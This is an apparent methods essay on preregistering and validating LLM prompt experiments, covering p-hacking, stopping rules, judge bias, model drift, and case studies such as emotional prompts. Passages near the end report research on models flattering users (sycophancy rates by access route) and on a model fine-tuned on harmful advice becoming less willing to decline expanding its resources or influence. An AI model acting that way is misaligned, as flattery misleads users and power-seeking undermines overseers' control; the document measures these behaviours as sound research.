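In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) use models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. In a passage that Vaccaro quotes, they doubt that pre-registration is useful for such work. The expense of a traditional experiment discourages researchers from repeating it until it succeeds. But when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of pre-registration.

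Vaccaro, like Lin, concludes the opposite, that registration has to restrain researchers because cost no longer does. Vaccaro makes a comparison with meta-analysis, which combines the results of published studies. Reanalysing the literature is also nearly free, yet researchers in that field now widely endorse registration.

The objection makes more sense for Horton and colleagues' work. They use simulations to find ideas worth testing and say the results still need confirmation from real people, so a false lead has a good chance of failing later. An A/B evaluation has no such second stage, because the model itself is the subject and the team may deploy the new prompt the next day.

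Other people can repeat cheap experiments, and some machine-learning researchers consider published code a sufficient safeguard. Vaccaro replies that the code reproduces only the final version of the experiment and omits the earlier ones. If a prompt did well by luck, anyone who reruns it on the same tasks will probably see some of the same luck.

Another objection is that a team can explore first and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro answers this with the compulsory pilot history. A dishonest researcher can still lie in it, but lying is riskier in a dated public statement, especially if the researcher must also share raw outputs.

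A more reliable safeguard is to use new tasks for the registered test. In the invented study, 40% of the variance in the task-level differences comes from real differences between tasks. Suppose a prompt with no average effect gains 8 points on 20 pilot tasks by luck. On average, 40% of that gain, or 3.2 points, arose because the tasks happened to suit the prompt, and it will reappear if the team reruns them. The expected gain on 20 new tasks is zero. A team that uses new tasks can therefore explore as much as it likes beforehand without raising the false-positive rate of the registered test.

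### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter method. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it with a rule that defines which future models are eligible. The confirmatory analysis uses the first eligible model released after registration, so the researcher can't tune prompts on that model before registering.

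They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. Capable chatbots had not yet been released to the public, so the correct number of AI reviews is zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days to change people's diets, so models should choose the second day about half the time.

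Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations, which differed in wording, temperature and other settings, on 20 models from four companies. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model using it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether each hack also worked on the next model released.

| Test | Hacks on one model | Failed on the next model |
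|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Their own registered test (both questions) | 7 | 6 (86%) |

For the last row, Thomas and colleagues registered their plan in March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. The 86% is based on only seven cases, so its 95% Wilson interval is wide, from 49% to 97%. In the larger tests, even a researcher who deliberately registered the most promising configuration failed at least 60% of the time.

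Many of the hacks in the diary test may have been due to chance. In the published results, about 24% of all combinations of model and configuration reached 53%. Of the configurations that reached it on one model, 27% did so again on the next, so success on one model barely predicted success on another. A new set of diaries might have exposed these hacks just as well as a new model. In the review test, only 12% of all combinations reached the 3% mark, but 26% of the hacks carried over to the next model, so some configurations did have a lasting tendency to produce false positives.

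Waiting for a newer model without registering would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that produced a hack, and a researcher free to search among configurations would have found it.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might name the model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score, and state what happens if a company launches a new family. The median wait was about ten days in the period Thomas and colleagues studied.

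The larger drawback is that the method tests a different claim. A team improving a product built on one model needs to know how the prompt works on that model. If the effect disappears on the next release, the prompt may still help on the current one, since models can respond differently to the same instruction. Such a team should register a test on its own model with new tasks. The next-model method suits broader claims, such as the claim that telling language models to admit uncertainty makes them more honest. A team interested in both could register the two tests together.

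### Deciding when to stop

The plan for the invented study allows one analysis, after all 120 runs. Suppose the team instead tests its results after every four tasks and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. If the new prompt has no effect, each test is another chance of a false positive. Two evenly spaced tests raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%, five raise it to about 14%, and ten to about 19%. Adding "just a few more tasks" to a study that ended at p = 0.07 and then testing again also raises the rate, even if the team had planned only one test.

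A planned sequential design allows early looks at the data but requires stronger evidence at each. The O'Brien–Fleming method is very strict at first and close to the usual 0.05 at the end. With two looks, p has to be below about 0.005 halfway through or 0.048 at the end. With five, the limits are about 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.008, 0.023 and 0.041. The total false-positive rate stays at 5%, and the final analysis loses little power. Pocock's method uses the same limit at every look, about 0.016 for five looks, which makes early stopping easier but the final test harder to pass.

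These designs save little when the whole study has 20 tasks. Under the O'Brien–Fleming limit, the invented study could stop after ten tasks only if the observed difference were at least about 18 points. An early look could still be worthwhile if runs are expensive and the new prompt might do serious damage.

Larger studies can save more model calls. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for details that change a model's decisions on job, loan and university applications without appearing in its written reasoning. For each detail, such as fluency in Spanish, their software created two versions of every application and compared the decisions with McNemar's test. It started with about 200 applications and doubled the number at each stage, using O'Brien–Fleming limits to judge significance. It also dropped a detail if simulations gave it less than a 1%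 chance of ever reaching significance, which can't create false positives. Together, the two rules saved about a third of the model calls.

Another option is to stop collecting data at a chosen precision. Lin's example is to run a questionnaire until the 95% interval for the mean score is no wider than ±0.2 on a five-point scale. This hardly affects the false-positive rate, because the interval's width depends on the spread of the scores and not on how far the mean is from zero.

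### A registered study of decompiled code

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, September 2026) is a good example of what registration can and can't catch. A decompiler turns a finished program back into source code, but the original variable names are lost, so the output has names like iVar1 and param_1. Language models can replace these with sensible names like "count". Asjad investigated whether a model works such names out from the code or recalls them from similar programs.

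In a small paired comparison, the model processed each function as the decompiler had produced it and again with the variable names scrambled so that nobody could trace a variable from one line to the next. If the model relied on tracing variables, the names it produced should have been less similar to the originals in the scrambled arm. A third arm renamed the variables consistently, which removed only the hints about data types that the decompiler puts in its names (the "i" in iVar1 stands for integer). Asjad used 25 textbook functions and, after committing the plan, wrote 20 new ones that no model could have memorised.

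The registered rule required p below 0.05 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a rank-based alternative to the paired t-test, on five pairs. With five pairs, this test, like the exact McNemar test, cannot give a p below 0.0625, so no result could have met the criterion. Running the analysis on simulated data before registration would have revealed this.

Asjad reported the mistake and registered two extensions, first to 12 functions in each set and then to all of them. With 12 functions per set, removing the type hints seemed to make the names worse in both sets.

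| Functions | Effect of type hints with 12 functions | Effect with the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | +0.054 (p = 0.021) | −0.005 (p = 0.65, 25 functions) |
| New | +0.031 (p = 0.034) | +0.019 (p = 0.12, 20 functions) |

On this similarity scale, the distance from chance to a good synonym is only about 0.17 to 0.20, so 0.054 would have been a sizeable effect. If the study had ended at 12 functions, it would have had two significant findings to report. Both effects vanished on the full sets, where none of the six comparisons was significant, and six more comparisons on a second model, from another company, were also null. Asjad had promised in the registration to give a changed conclusion as much prominence as a confirmed one.

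The plan also settled which tests to rely on. The model improved the names more in textbook functions than in new ones, as Asjad had predicted. A bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero, but the two rank tests named in the plan gave p-values of about 0.08. Asjad followed the plan and called the result undecided.

Other mistakes got through. In the first version of the experiment, the scrambling consistently replaced each name with another one, so every link between the uses of a variable survived. A complete draft of the paper drew conclusions about those links before outside readers caught the problem. In the corrected version, 28% of the links survived, roughly what chance would produce. Registration could not have helped, because Asjad would have repeated the wrong comparison by following the original plan.

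Asjad had also registered a tool that checks whether two pieces of code do the same thing, but had not first tried it on decompiled code. It gave useful information on only 9% of the pairs, below the registered minimum of 20%, which made three of the six hypotheses untestable. Of the other three, one was false and two remained undecided. A team that plans to use a judge model should therefore try it on a few real outputs before registering.

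The main experiments and the test of the second model cost about 6 dollars in model calls, which makes them the kind of cheap experiment Horton and colleagues had in mind. Registration still affected the conclusions. One weakness is that the plan's date came from Asjad's own code repository, whose history Asjad later rewrote to tidy the authorship records. Asjad published a list matching the old entries to the new ones, but an independent registry would have avoided any doubt about the date.

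### Reporting deviations

Readers can't assume that a registered study followed its plan, because many don't. In *The preregistration halo*, Collins describes a paper on replication that claimed to have registered all its confirmatory tests and analyses. Bak-Coleman and Devezer checked the registration and found no mention of the analysis behind the claim in the paper's title.

Lakens distinguishes five reasons for deviating from a plan. All of them could arise in the invented study.

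| Reason | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | The provider withdraws the model after 80 runs | Restart both arms on the new version and report the partial data |
| Error in the plan | The decision rule requires a result that the test cannot produce | Correct the rule and call the original test undecided |
| Missing information | The plan does not mention answers cut off at the length limit | Choose a rule before looking at the scores by arm, and show the result under the alternatives |
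| Violated assumption | Two tasks account for nearly the whole difference | Keep the t-test and add a method that is less sensitive to extreme values |
| False supporting assumption | The judge cannot tell honest answers from evasive ones | Have people rescore the answers, and treat the original scores as uninformative |

A deviation can make a conclusion more accurate even though it gives the team more freedom to get the result it wants. Replacing a judge that doesn't work is better than keeping it just because the plan specified it. For each change, Lakens asks researchers to state when, where and why they made it, and how it affects the strength of the test. Lin adds that they must still report the original analysis next to the revised one. Teams can report all this much more easily from a dated log than by reconstructing their decisions months later. Asjad kept such a log and never overwrote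 old numbers.

Suppose the team discovers after the analysis that task 14 contains a mistake that makes its scenario impossible. The mean difference is 7.9 points (p = 0.04) with all 20 tasks and 7.1 points (p = 0.07) without task 14. The team should report both results, explain the mistake and give the date it was found. Dropping the task weakens the case for the new prompt, so readers have little reason to suspect the team's motives. If dropping it had moved p from 0.07 to 0.04, readers would want to know whether the team had checked the other 19 tasks just as carefully.

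## Checking for errors that more data will not remove

A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. Suppose the new prompt has no effect on honesty but makes answers longer, and the judge model gives longer answers 3 extra points. The expected difference is then 3 points however many tasks the team writes. The chance that this bias produces a significant result is about 13% with 20 tasks, 39% with 80 and 92% with 320.

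The psychologists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell sorted the ways an experiment can mislead into four kinds of validity problem. **Statistical-conclusion validity** concerns whether the data justify a claim that the arms differ, or that they don't. **Internal validity** concerns whether the change of prompt caused the difference, rather than something else, such as the date of the runs. **Construct validity** concerns whether the prompt and the score represent what the team calls them, such as "an instruction to be honest" and "honesty". **External validity** concerns whether the result holds for other tasks, models and settings. Low power, a treatment that never acts and a set of tasks that leaves no room for improvement are all problems of statistical-conclusion validity, but more data fixes only low power.

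### Checking that the treatment acted

Teams often build arm B with software that replaces one sentence of the old prompt. If the search text differs from the sentence in the prompt by even one character, such as a long dash instead of a hyphen, Python's replace function leaves the prompt unchanged and gives no error message. Both arms then run the same prompt, and extra tasks only produce a more precise estimate of zero. The team can rule this out by saving the exact text it sends in each arm and comparing the two before the first full run.

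Even when the text arrives, the mechanism under test may not start. The three answer-checking methods that Sethi tested never replaced an answer on the 60 mathematics problems, so that null result is no evidence about whether replacing answers helps. On tasks in a simulated house, the same methods intervened in only 1.3% to 4.3% of decisions. Sethi recommends publishing the intervention rate with every result.

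A prompt can have an intervention rate too. If the new prompt tells the model to admit when it is unsure, the team can count the answers in each arm that do so. If it finds 4 in arm A's 60 runs and 5 in arm B's 60, the model mostly ignored the instruction, and a null result on honesty shows only that this wording didn't work.

For agents, software can log some of this automatically. Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, tested skills, which are short instruction documents that an agent can open when needed, and recorded each time the agent opened one. They point out that opening a skill doesn't prove the agent followed it. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, separates five things an evaluation can measure: whether the agent could see a skill, whether a search ranked it highly, whether the agent loaded it, whether the agent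 followed it, and whether the task succeeded.

The team shouldn't use the intervention rate to select data, and should keep the runs in which the treatment didn't act. The agent decides when to open a skill, so, as Zhang explains, runs with and without one may involve tasks of different difficulty. Kang and colleagues kept every run in the comparison, whether or not the agent had opened a skill. The intervention rate still helps readers interpret the main result.

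A treatment can also affect answers when the model doesn't visibly use it. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, examined 81 cases in which an agent answered a question about financial documents correctly without skills and incorrectly with them. They attributed 14 of these to skills that the agent never opened, because the skills' short descriptions were in its prompt throughout. As one sign of this effect, they looked for questions that went wrong with several collections of skills. However, they compared every collection with the same single run without skills. If that run answered a question correctly by luck, the question would seem to go wrong with all the collections.

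### Tasks with no room to improve

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 programming tasks, once with a skill written for the task and once without. Each task's score was the share of automatic tests that the finished code passed. On 37 tasks, the model already passed at least 90% of the tests without the skill. The average score was only 0.3 percentage points higher with the skill.

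| Tests passed without the skill | Tasks | Average change with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 37 | −0.5 points |
| 50% to 90% | 10 | +3.6 points |
| Under 50% | 2 | 0 |

Four tasks account for all of these changes. Three in the middle group improved, by 18, 14 and 4 points, and one in the top group fell from 100% to 80%. Each task was run only once per arm, so any of the four changes could be noise. The table is therefore better evidence of where a gain was possible than of where skills help.

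Zhou and colleagues also compared the agents' actions step by step. They counted 522 instances of five patterns, such as copying text from the skill or creating files that nobody had requested, and concluded that the pass rate had hidden large changes in behaviour. This is probably partly right, but two runs without the skill would also have differed from each other. Without a comparison of two such runs, it's hard to say how many of the 522 instances the skills caused.

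A team that finds its tasks too easy will usually swap some for harder ones, which can introduce a new bias. Suppose it pilots many tasks with the old prompt, keeps those with low scores and reuses the pilot scores as its data for arm A. Some of those scores were low by chance. In the invented study, run-to-run noise makes up 12% of the variance in a task's average over three runs (75 out of 625). If the chosen tasks scored 15 points below the full set, running the same prompt again would raise their average by about 0.12 × 15 = 1.8 points, and the team would wrongly attribute that rise to the new prompt. It can avoid this bias by choosing its tasks from the pilot and then collecting fresh runs in both arms.

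### Control text for longer prompts

Suppose the new prompt adds 150 words about honesty and scores rise. The content of those words may have caused the rise, or any 150 extra words might have had the same effect. A third arm that adds 150 neutral words to the old prompt, perhaps about the company's history, can separate the two explanations. The difference between arm B and this control measures the effect of the content, and the difference between the control and arm A measures the effect of adding text. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a similar control with random text for studies of how examples in a prompt change a model's internal representations.

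Controls like these have produced mixed results. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), persuasive false text made models give wrong answers to questions about images. Accuracy stayed close to 100% with neutral paragraphs of the same length, so the text's content caused the errors rather than its length.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) found nearly the opposite. Models that read several candidate solutions before answering did worse than models that solved the problem afresh. In a registered control, the researchers replaced the candidates with solutions to unrelated problems of about the same length, and much of the loss remained. This counts against the idea that something specific to the relevant solutions misled the models. But 104 of the 192 wrong answers in the control matched an answer from one of the unrelated solutions, so the control couldn't separate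 the effect of a long prompt from the effect of having answers to copy.

In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) turned the idea into a registered decision rule. The study tested whether small models fix faulty programs more often when the prompt describes typical errors. To count as a success, the description had to beat a baseline without it and then beat a placebo with the same layout but no useful content. On 40 hard cases, the placebo led to 12 solutions and the real description to 10. İşcan rightly doesn't conclude that the two are equivalent, since 40 cases could reveal only a large difference.

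This rule lowers a small study's power and requires more runs. In the invented study, the chance that arm B significantly beats both the old prompt and a neutral control is about 17%, compared with 27% for the old prompt alone, and the third arm adds 60 runs. Running only two arms, with the old prompt padded to the length of the new one, avoids the extra runs, but the comparison then no longer includes the prompt that the company uses.

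Whether a team needs the control depends on its claim. Zhang notes that if the question is whether to deploy a component as it stands, the extra computation it uses is part of the treatment. The same applies to length. A team that only wants to know whether to adopt prompt B can compare it with prompt A directly, but a team needs matched text to claim that the instruction to be honest made the difference.

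### Judges that reward what the prompt names

A judge doesn't have to be perfect for a comparison to work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan, argues that biases cancel if they are the same in both arms. For example, a judge that scores every answer 5 points too high doesn't change the difference between the arms. But if the judge favours some feature of an answer and the new prompt produces more of that feature, the bias doesn't cancel.

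*LLM Preamble Experiments*, an online account of two pre-registered studies, shows how much this can matter. The studies tested system prompts for writing Python code and collected 1,290 pieces of code and 25,140 ratings. In the main run, ten models wrote code for seven tasks under nine prompts, and the same ten models judged it. According to its page *Preamble content is load-bearing*, a long list of instructions raised scores by an estimated 4.6 points out of 100 compared with no system prompt, while telling the model it was a junior developer lowered them by 6.0.

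After the main run, the project tried three more prompts on one task, with ten pieces of code per prompt. *Preamble effects are governed by rubric overlap, not by "expertness"* reports the results.

| Prompt | Change from no system prompt | p |
|---|---|---|
| Expert tone, goals outside the judges' criteria, such as speed and compactness | −15.5 points | 0.0001 |
| Expert tone, playing down the judges' criteria | −15.4 points | 0.0001 |
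| Plain list of the judges' criteria | +1.5 points | 0.50 |

The project concludes that a prompt raises scores to the extent that it names what the judges measure. There is strong evidence that focusing on the wrong goals hurts scores, since an expert-sounding prompt that did so scored as badly as one that dismissed the judges' criteria. The evidence that naming the right criteria helps is weak. *Bare enumeration captures most of the positive effect; expert framing is decorative* credits the plain list with about 70% of the largest possible gain, but that figure is 1.5 points divided by 2.1, and chance could easily explain the 1.5. The main run was confirmatory, but this explanation is exploratory because the three prompts came after that run and covered only one task.

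According to the project's page *Pre-registration*, the 11 detailed criteria make up only 10% of the score, and the rest comes from ratings of the comments and coding style. So the criteria could explain at most 10 of the 15.5 points lost. The comments probably explain much of the remainder, because the model wrote visibly fewer explanatory notes when the prompt asked for compact code. The relevant overlap therefore includes everything the judges rate, not just the listed criteria.

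The judges may have applied their criteria correctly, since the code did change, but it would be a mistake to call the higher-scoring code better in general. According to the project's *Limitations* page, the prompt about compactness would have won if the judges had scored compactness. This is plausible, but the project included no rescoring to test it and no human raters.

In the invented study, the team can start by marking every term that appears in both the new prompt and the rubric. If the prompt includes "mention your uncertainty" and the rubric awards points for doing so, a higher score may mean only that the model followed the instruction. The team could then register an additional outcome that the prompt doesn't name, such as whether the factual claims are true. It could also ask a colleague to choose the more honest answer in 20 unlabelled pairs. To test for a bias towards length,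 it can add a harmless closing paragraph to 20 answers from arm A and have the judge score both versions, since any consistent gain comes from the added paragraph.

Automatic graders need checking too. The grader that Tank and Nama used for spreadsheets couldn't calculate some Excel formulas, so it marked correct formulas as failures. A skill that encouraged formulas instead of typed values would have looked harmful. In one group of office tasks, Kang and colleagues found that 207 of 1,677 failed runs differed from the expected result only in the text or labels of a support ticket. Reading ten failures from each arm would often reveal faults like these.

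### Models that change during the study

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly an evaluating model shaped the preferences of an agent that adapts to it. The same procedure was run eight times in May and eight times in June on the same dated version of GPT-4o. The average was 1.18 in May, and the result was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper infers that OpenAI silently updated the model. A fault in the researchers' software could also produce eight exact zeros, although they checked that the procedure and the model name were the same.

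The paper puts the power of this comparison above 99.9%, but high power does not protect against drift. If the researchers had tested one prompt in May and the other in June, they would almost certainly have found a significant effect that neither prompt had caused.

Smaller shifts can also obscure the effect of a prompt. When Kang and colleagues reran 24 tasks without skills, the pass rate was 25.8%, compared with 33.8% in earlier runs. Some of that 8-point drop may be chance, but it is more than twice the largest average gain from skills on the same benchmark (3.8 points). For three of the benchmark's five groups of tasks, Kang and colleagues had compared new runs with skills to old runs without them, and they acknowledge that this comparison can't rule out drift.

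Providers' documents are not enough to establish when a change happened. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't date its changes to how it serves an unchanged model. From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

The best defence against the model changing during the evaluation is to interleave the arms. If the team finishes arm A before starting arm B, and the model's scores drop by 8 points in between, the comparison is wrong by 8 points. If it runs each task in both arms within a few minutes, in random order, the drop affects both arms about equally and mostly cancels. Interleaving needs no extra runs, but the estimate then averages over two versions of the model, which matters if they respond differently to the prompt.

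Reference questions can show whether a model's behaviour has changed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's behaviour in June and August under the same version name. The model used extra reasoning in 59% of runs in June and in all runs in August. One component of its bias halved while another stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have missed the change. The paper advises researchers to record the dates of their runs and keep a few fixed behavioural measurements for comparison. A small team could run five reference questions on the first and last day of its evaluation.

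The team can also compare a prompt with itself. Any difference must then come from chance or from a fault in the procedure. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of two models, with each version answering every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. Kaplan also found that results from the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, and therefore warned against treating differences of that size as real when the runs came from different instances.

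For the invented study, comparing a second set of 60 runs of prompt A with the first would give a difference with a standard error of 2.7 points. This check could reliably detect only biases of about 8 points or more, so finding no clear difference would not rule out a 5-point bias. It would still catch large faults, such as different settings in the two arms. The team can do a rougher check without new runs by comparing the first and second repeats within arm A. Neither check can detect a biased judge or an effect of prompt length, because the prompt is the same in both sets of runs.

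Even at temperature 0, repeating an identical request can change the answer, and the change can look like an improvement. All six methods that Sethi tested on the 60 mathematics problems corrected the same wrong answer from the simple approach. That problem was the only one on which repeated identical requests gave different answers, so Sethi attributed the gain to noise. The six corrections are much weaker evidence than six separate successes would be, because they all depend on one unstable answer.

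### Other models and access routes

Researchers usually use software to send requests directly to a model through an application programming interface (API). Most of the public uses a chat website or app, where the provider may add hidden instructions, safety filters or memory. Klem and Peters (2026) tested whether this difference changes how readily models flatter or side with users. Their pre-registered study, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, collected 57,000 responses from four models.

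The prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers measured whether the model validated the user, softened its criticism, or accepted the user's view of the situation. They also described the same conflict from each side and checked whether the model cleared both parties of blame.

| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic through the chat interface |
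|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek's reversal came from the two-sided conflicts, where it cleared both parties in 82.3% of cases through the API but only 43.0% through the chat interface. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the main differences, because when Klem and Peters repeated the chat runs three times, 15 of the 16 comparisons led to the same conclusion each time. The design can't show which feature of the chat products was responsible.

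These differences are in how often a behaviour occurs, not in how much a prompt changes it. A new prompt could reduce sycophancy equally in the API and the chat product. But in the chat product, the prompt is combined with other instructions, which could dilute its effect or already include the same request. A team that wants to make a claim about the chat product should test the prompt there.

Settings can matter just as much within one route. Kaplan compared a model trained on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, with a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched on, the model trained on harmful advice declined to expand its own resources or influence only 1 point less often, but with reasoning switched off the difference was 30 points. An evaluation that used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed this effect.

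Testing a second model on the 20 tasks, with one run per task in each arm, takes 40 more runs. If the second model's scores vary as much as the first's, the minimum detectable effect would be about 15 points, so this check can reveal a large reversal but can't confirm a 5-point effect. A team with no money for more runs can limit its claim to the model, settings and access route it tested.

### What registration can expose

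Some of these errors are visible in a detailed plan before the first run, while others appear only in the data.

| Possible error | Kind of validity | What a reader can check in the plan | What only the runs can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment doesn't act | Statistical-conclusion | Whether the team will measure this | How often it acted |
| The tasks leave no room to improve | Statistical-conclusion | Pilot scores in arm A | Scores at the limit in the main study |
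| The prompts differ in other ways | Construct | The full text of both prompts | Whether the extra text has an effect |
| The judge rewards what the prompt names | Construct | Terms shared by the prompt and the rubric | How the judge scores padded or reworded answers |
| The model changes between arms | Internal | The order and dates of the runs | Changes in the reference answers |
| The result holds for one model or route | External | The model, the settings and the scope of the claim | Results with other models or routes |

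Readers can find these errors in a plan only if it includes the text of the prompts and the rubric. The sentence "We will compare an honest prompt with a standard prompt" doesn't show how long the prompts are or how much they overlap with the rubric.

A record of changes to the plan is useful for the same reason. Before its main run, the preamble project found that none of its 11 original scoring criteria was "active" in the code the models wrote. It replaced them, confirmed that the nine new criteria it checked were active, and logged the change. This was sensible, since a rubric that never detects a fault can't distinguish between prompts. But the final rubric was chosen partly because it could register differences, so its scores may overstate how much system prompts matter for code quality in general. Readers can take that into account only because the project published the log.

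## Judging a positive result

Suppose the team's 20-task study finds a significant improvement, and the team has ruled out the errors described in the previous section. The new prompt may well be better, but its true effect is probably smaller than the estimate. How much the result should persuade a reader depends on the study's power, how many analyses the team tried, and how plausible the effect was beforehand.

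### Why significant estimates are too high

Under the normal approximation, an estimate in the invented study must be at least 6.9 points from zero to be significant. The true effect is 5 points, so every significant improvement overstates it.

If many teams ran this study, about 29% would get a significant result (27% with the t-test), and their estimates would average 9.2 points, or 1.8 times the true effect. The other 71% of estimates would average 3.3 points. All the estimates together would average 5 points, the true effect, so the method is unbiased. Publishing or acting on only the significant estimates introduces the bias.

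| Tasks | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 points | 17% | 12.5 points | 2.5 times |
| 20 | 6.9 points | 29% | 9.2 points | 1.8 times |
| 50 | 4.4 points | 61% | 6.4 points | 1.3 times |
| 80 | 3.5 points | 81% | 5.6 points | 1.1 times |

Significant results are less reliable when the true effect is smaller. If the new prompt improved scores by only 1 point, significant results from 20 tasks would exaggerate the effect about eightfold, and one in five would have the wrong sign.

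A team that plans its next study around an exaggerated estimate will make that study too small. The formula gives about 24 tasks for 80% power to detect a 9.2-point effect, but with 24 tasks the chance of detecting the true 5-point effect is only about a third. If the second study misses the effect, the team may wrongly conclude that the first result was a false positive.

The confidence interval is a better guide than the estimate. The interval around the 9.2-point estimate runs from about 2 to 16 points, which includes the true value.

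### How far a significant result should move a reader

A reader might expect 25% of prompts like the team's to have a real effect of 5 points and the rest to have none. Of 400 such prompts, 100 would be effective, and with 29% power, 29 of those would give a significant result. So would 15 of the 300 ineffective prompts, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Since 29 of the 44 significant results would come from effective prompts, a significant result should raise the reader's probability of a real effect from 25% to 66%.

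| Study | Power | False-positive rate | Significant and real | Significant but false | Probability that the effect is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks | 29% | 5% | 29 | 15 | 66% |
| About 80 tasks | 80% | 5% | 80 | 15 | 84% |
| Undisclosed search | 60% | 30% | 60 | 90 | 40% |

In the last row, the team tried several scoring rules and exclusions and reported one that gave a significant result. This doubled the chance of detecting a real effect but made a false positive six times as likely, so a significant result raises the probability that the effect is real only from 25% to 40%.

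Pre-registration protects the 5% false-positive rate, but it doesn't guarantee the study's power or the reader's initial 25% probability that the claim is true, which depends on other evidence about such prompts. If a surprising claim starts at 10%, a positive result from the 20-task study raises its probability to only 39%.

The 5% also holds only if the comparison is unbiased. With the biased judge from the previous section, 92% of useless prompts would show a significant effect in a study of 320 tasks. A significant result would then raise the reader's 25% to only 27%, even if the team had registered everything.

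The calculation allows for effects in either direction. A reader who thinks only an improvement is possible should use a false-positive rate of 2.5%, which raises the probability for the 20-task study from 66% to 80%. The calculation also treats all significant results alike. If p is only just below 0.05, the study's probability is about 50% instead of 66%.

### Emotional prompts

Research on emotional prompts shows how such problems develop over several years. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to ordinary prompts, a method they called EmotionPrompt. They tested 11 such sentences on six models and reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction, a set of 24 simple language tasks, and 115% on 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench benchmark.

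Both figures are for the best of the 11 sentences. The table gives scores averaged over the six models. "Generated" means software wrote the original prompt.

| Tasks and original prompt | Original score | Average of 11 sentences | Best result | Relative gain of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 7% |
| Instruction Induction, generated | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 7% |
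| Instruction Induction with examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 9% |
| Instruction Induction with examples, generated | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 8% |
| BIG-Bench | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 17% |
| BIG-Bench, generated | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 213% |

The 8% is the average of the first four gains, and the 115% is the average of 17% and 213%. The 213% comes from a rise of 5 points on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert performance. Because the baseline was close to 0, a modest rise in points became a very large percentage.

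Choosing the best sentence also inflates the gain. If 11 sentences had the same effect and independent errors, the best one would score about 1.6 standard errors above its true score on average. Li and colleagues chose the winners using the same results they reported. For an ordinary prompt without examples, the average sentence added only 0.3 points on Instruction Induction and 0.5 on BIG-Bench. When the prompt included examples, the gain was about 2 points and appeared in all six models, so selection doesn't explain all of the gain.

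The same paper reports that emotional sentences raised truthfulness by 19% and informativeness by 12% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite false answers. These figures match the percentage-point gains from picking the best sentence separately for each model and each measure. The sentence that made ChatGPT's answers most informative lowered its truthfulness from 75% to 61%. Averaged over all 11 sentences and the three models tested, truthfulness rose by 3 points and informativeness fell by 5.

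*The Good, The Bad, and Why* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed this with 940,200 evaluations on 50 tasks and reported that emotional text improved language understanding by about 14% and reasoning by about 12%. The large number of evaluations reduces run-to-run noise, but the sample is still only 50 tasks.

A much larger test found no such benefit. In *Sticks and Stones*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues ran 28,000 trials on five recent models and four reasoning benchmarks. They gave each question positive, negative and neutral wording, so the comparisons were within tasks. They specified four hypotheses in advance. One theory predicted that praise would make models less accurate by encouraging flattery, and another that threats would do so by imitating the effect of stress on people.

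Accuracy differed by only 0.04 percentage points between positive and negative wording (95% interval −0.34 to 0.42), while earlier studies of flattery and stress had reported effects of 2 to 5 points. Both scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below neutral wording. The p-value for this drop was about 0.02 before correction for multiple tests and 0.06 after, so the drop is suggestive at most.

After seeing the main result, Joshi and colleagues added a control with irrelevant but unemotional text. They report that the control supports the simpler explanation that any irrelevant text distracts the model. This explanation is plausible, but it needs its own registered test because the control was exploratory.

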